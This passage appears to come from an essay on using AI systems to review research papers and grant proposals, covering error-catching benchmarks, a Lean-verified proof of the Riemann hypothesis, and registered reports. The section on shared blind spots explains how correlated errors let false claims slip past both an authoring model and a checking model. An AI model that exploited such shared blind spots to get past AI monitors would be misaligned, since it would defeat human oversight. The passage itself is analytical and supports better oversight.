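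Newer critics can review whole papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and tested twelve AI systems on them. The errors ranged from typos to conclusions that reversed what a cited paper had found. The table gives the share of errors that five of the systems caught in the astrophysics papers.

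| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47% | 80% | 74% | 82% | 71% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27% | 91% | 71% | 56% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22% | 80% | 74% | 67% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9% | 56% | 33% | 49% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4% | 13% | 2% | 27% | 12% |

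The best systems used tools as well as reading the papers. Claude Code caught 91% of the numerical errors by writing small checks in Python. Skepthical, which the researchers built themselves, fetched the cited papers and checked whether the text described them accurately. Its advantage on citations disappeared in the machine-learning papers, perhaps because the other models had already been trained on that literature.

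On copies without planted errors, most systems had false-positive rates below 10%. But AI models, using computer algebra and code, decided which complaints were false, and the researchers compared the pipeline with a human annotator on only one paper. The test also covered only errors with a definite location, not novelty or significance.

Even correct comments take time to check. If a critic makes 50 comments on a paper and each takes two minutes to check, a reviewer will need an hour and 40 minutes, nearly as long as the BMJ reviewers spent on a whole paper. A critic that ranked its comments by how much each would change the verdict would be more useful than one that found a few more typos.

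### Blind spots that author and critic share

If a language model wrote a proposal and another one checks it, both may make the same mistake. Suppose that each accepts 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the share is

0.2² + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08

or twice as many. The correlation in this example comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), which found that two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims they checked. The researchers also tried reading the models' internal activity instead of their answers. This lowered the share to 9.1%, but only because the readings were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as before.

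*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve. A funder can reduce the overlap by choosing a critic from a developer other than the one whose models most applicants use, but this may help less as models improve.

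AI systems today differ considerably in which errors they miss. In Litvak's test of psychology papers, the other systems together caught most of the errors that the best one missed.

Models are also worse at correcting their own text than text from others. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls this a blind spot and reports an average rate of 64.5%. Making the models continue with a word that signals a correction removed most of the blind spot, so they often had the ability to fix the errors but didn't use it. Presenting a proposal to the critic as someone else's work should also help it use that ability, but can't give it knowledge that neither model has.

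Applicants can run the same critic before they submit, and many will fix what it finds. This is a real improvement if they change the plan as well as the wording. But the panel's critic will then find few flaws in anyone's proposal, and finding few flaws will be weaker evidence of quality than it was when only the panel had the critic.

### A proof that nobody had to read

Mathematicians can check an argument without judging how it reads. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Reading it at one line every ten seconds would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 working years.

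In Lean, an author writes a statement and then a proof made of steps small enough for a program called the kernel to check against the rules of logic. The kernel rejects the proof if any step is invalid, however clear the prose, confident the tone or famous the author. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independently written kernel accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes.

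The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code, several kernels had accepted it, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

People still had to judge whether that statement matched the conjecture. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because it allows the numbers to be zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This mistake would come to light because no proof could succeed, but a statement that is accidentally too weak can have a valid proof.

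For the Riemann hypothesis this risk was small. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof, and experts had examined it carefully. Other results are harder to vouch for. A recent formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them.

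A reader can also mistake what a formal proof covers. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of these, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a question from 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more than this. Still, a busy reader who sees "checked in Lean" on such a paper could easily assume that the main result was checked, when only a smaller one was.

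The kernel could also have faults. De Moura (2026), Lean's creator, notes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are good at finding them, and Lean's developers dealt with several in August 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, one of which has its own formal proof of consistency. To pass, a false proof would have to exploit a fault in every kernel that checked it, which is much harder than misleading several reviewers who all like the same kind of prose.

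People can be certain that a proof is correct without understanding it. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* is a 265-page guide for human readers, written with the help of AI models. It is unfinished and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Mathematicians also had to decide for themselves that the result matters. That was easy because they had cared about the conjecture for more than a century and a half, but a kernel cannot determine which of OpenAI's 722 papers deserve their attention.

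### Rerunning code and accepting studies early

Empirical research has no equivalent of the kernel, because logic alone can't show that a measurement was accurate, but a journal can still check some claims mechanically. If authors supply their data and code, the journal can rerun the analysis and compare the output with the paper. This would catch many of the mismatches that Zhang and colleagues found in papers by coding agents, but not invented data or a result that the authors chose from dozens of runs and reported alone.

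Registered reports deal with part of that problem. Authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect the data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if the plan is good enough, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. Once the study is done, reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether their conclusions fit the data.

Judging the methods before the results removes an important source of persuasion. The orthopaedic reviewers who rated the same methods more highly when the result was positive could not have done so without seeing the result. Authors also have less reason to search for a striking result, since they don't need one to get published.

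But the journal still makes its first decision on a text that describes future work, so a language model can polish it like any grant proposal. The journal's task is easier than a funder's, though, because it has to decide whether the study would answer its question, and a well-designed study can do so even if the idea fails. The Stanford reviewers who overrated AI ideas did so largely because they expected the methods to work. Funders usually have to predict whether a method will work, but reviewers of a registered report do not.

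### What a grant panel would still have to judge

A funder could separate the claims in a proposal that someone can check from those that call for judgment.

| Claim in a proposal | What someone can check | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "Our pilot data show an effect" | Rerun the code on the raw data | Whether the effect will hold elsewhere |
| "200 participants are enough" | Redo the calculation | Whether the assumed effect size is realistic |
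| "We will use an existing dataset" | Open it and look for the variables | Whether it suits the question |
| "Nobody has tried this" | Search the literature | Whether the difference from earlier work matters |
| "This could change the field" | Nothing yet | All of it |

The checks are worth having. The Stanford proposal relied on a dataset that did not exist, and anyone who tried to open it would have found out. But the last row weighs heavily in a grant decision. NIH's overall score is a prediction of impact, and the Marie Curie fellowships give only 20% of the marks to the plan for carrying out the work. Debate could give a panel the case against a project's importance, but the experiments so far have used questions with known answers, so they can't show whether this would improve judgments of promise.

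The earlier panel model gives a rough idea of what checking can achieve. Suppose that checkable features account for 30% of the variance in quality, and promise, which is unrelated to them, for the other 70%. Presentation is unrelated to either and, together with noise, adds a variance of 1.75 to the panel's judgment of promise. If the panel knows the checkable part exactly and gives each part the best possible weight, then

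validity = √(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 / 2.45) = 0.71

compared with 0.60 without the checks. If checkable features accounted for 70% of the variance, validity would be 0.86.

Those figures apply to all applications together. Among proposals that do equally well on the checks, only promise varies, and the panel's validity is √(0.7 / 2.45), or 0.53. More proposals will fall into this group as applicants use language models to correct their calculations and find suitable datasets. The panel will then see fewer unsound projects, but it will have to choose among the rest by their promise, which nobody can check.
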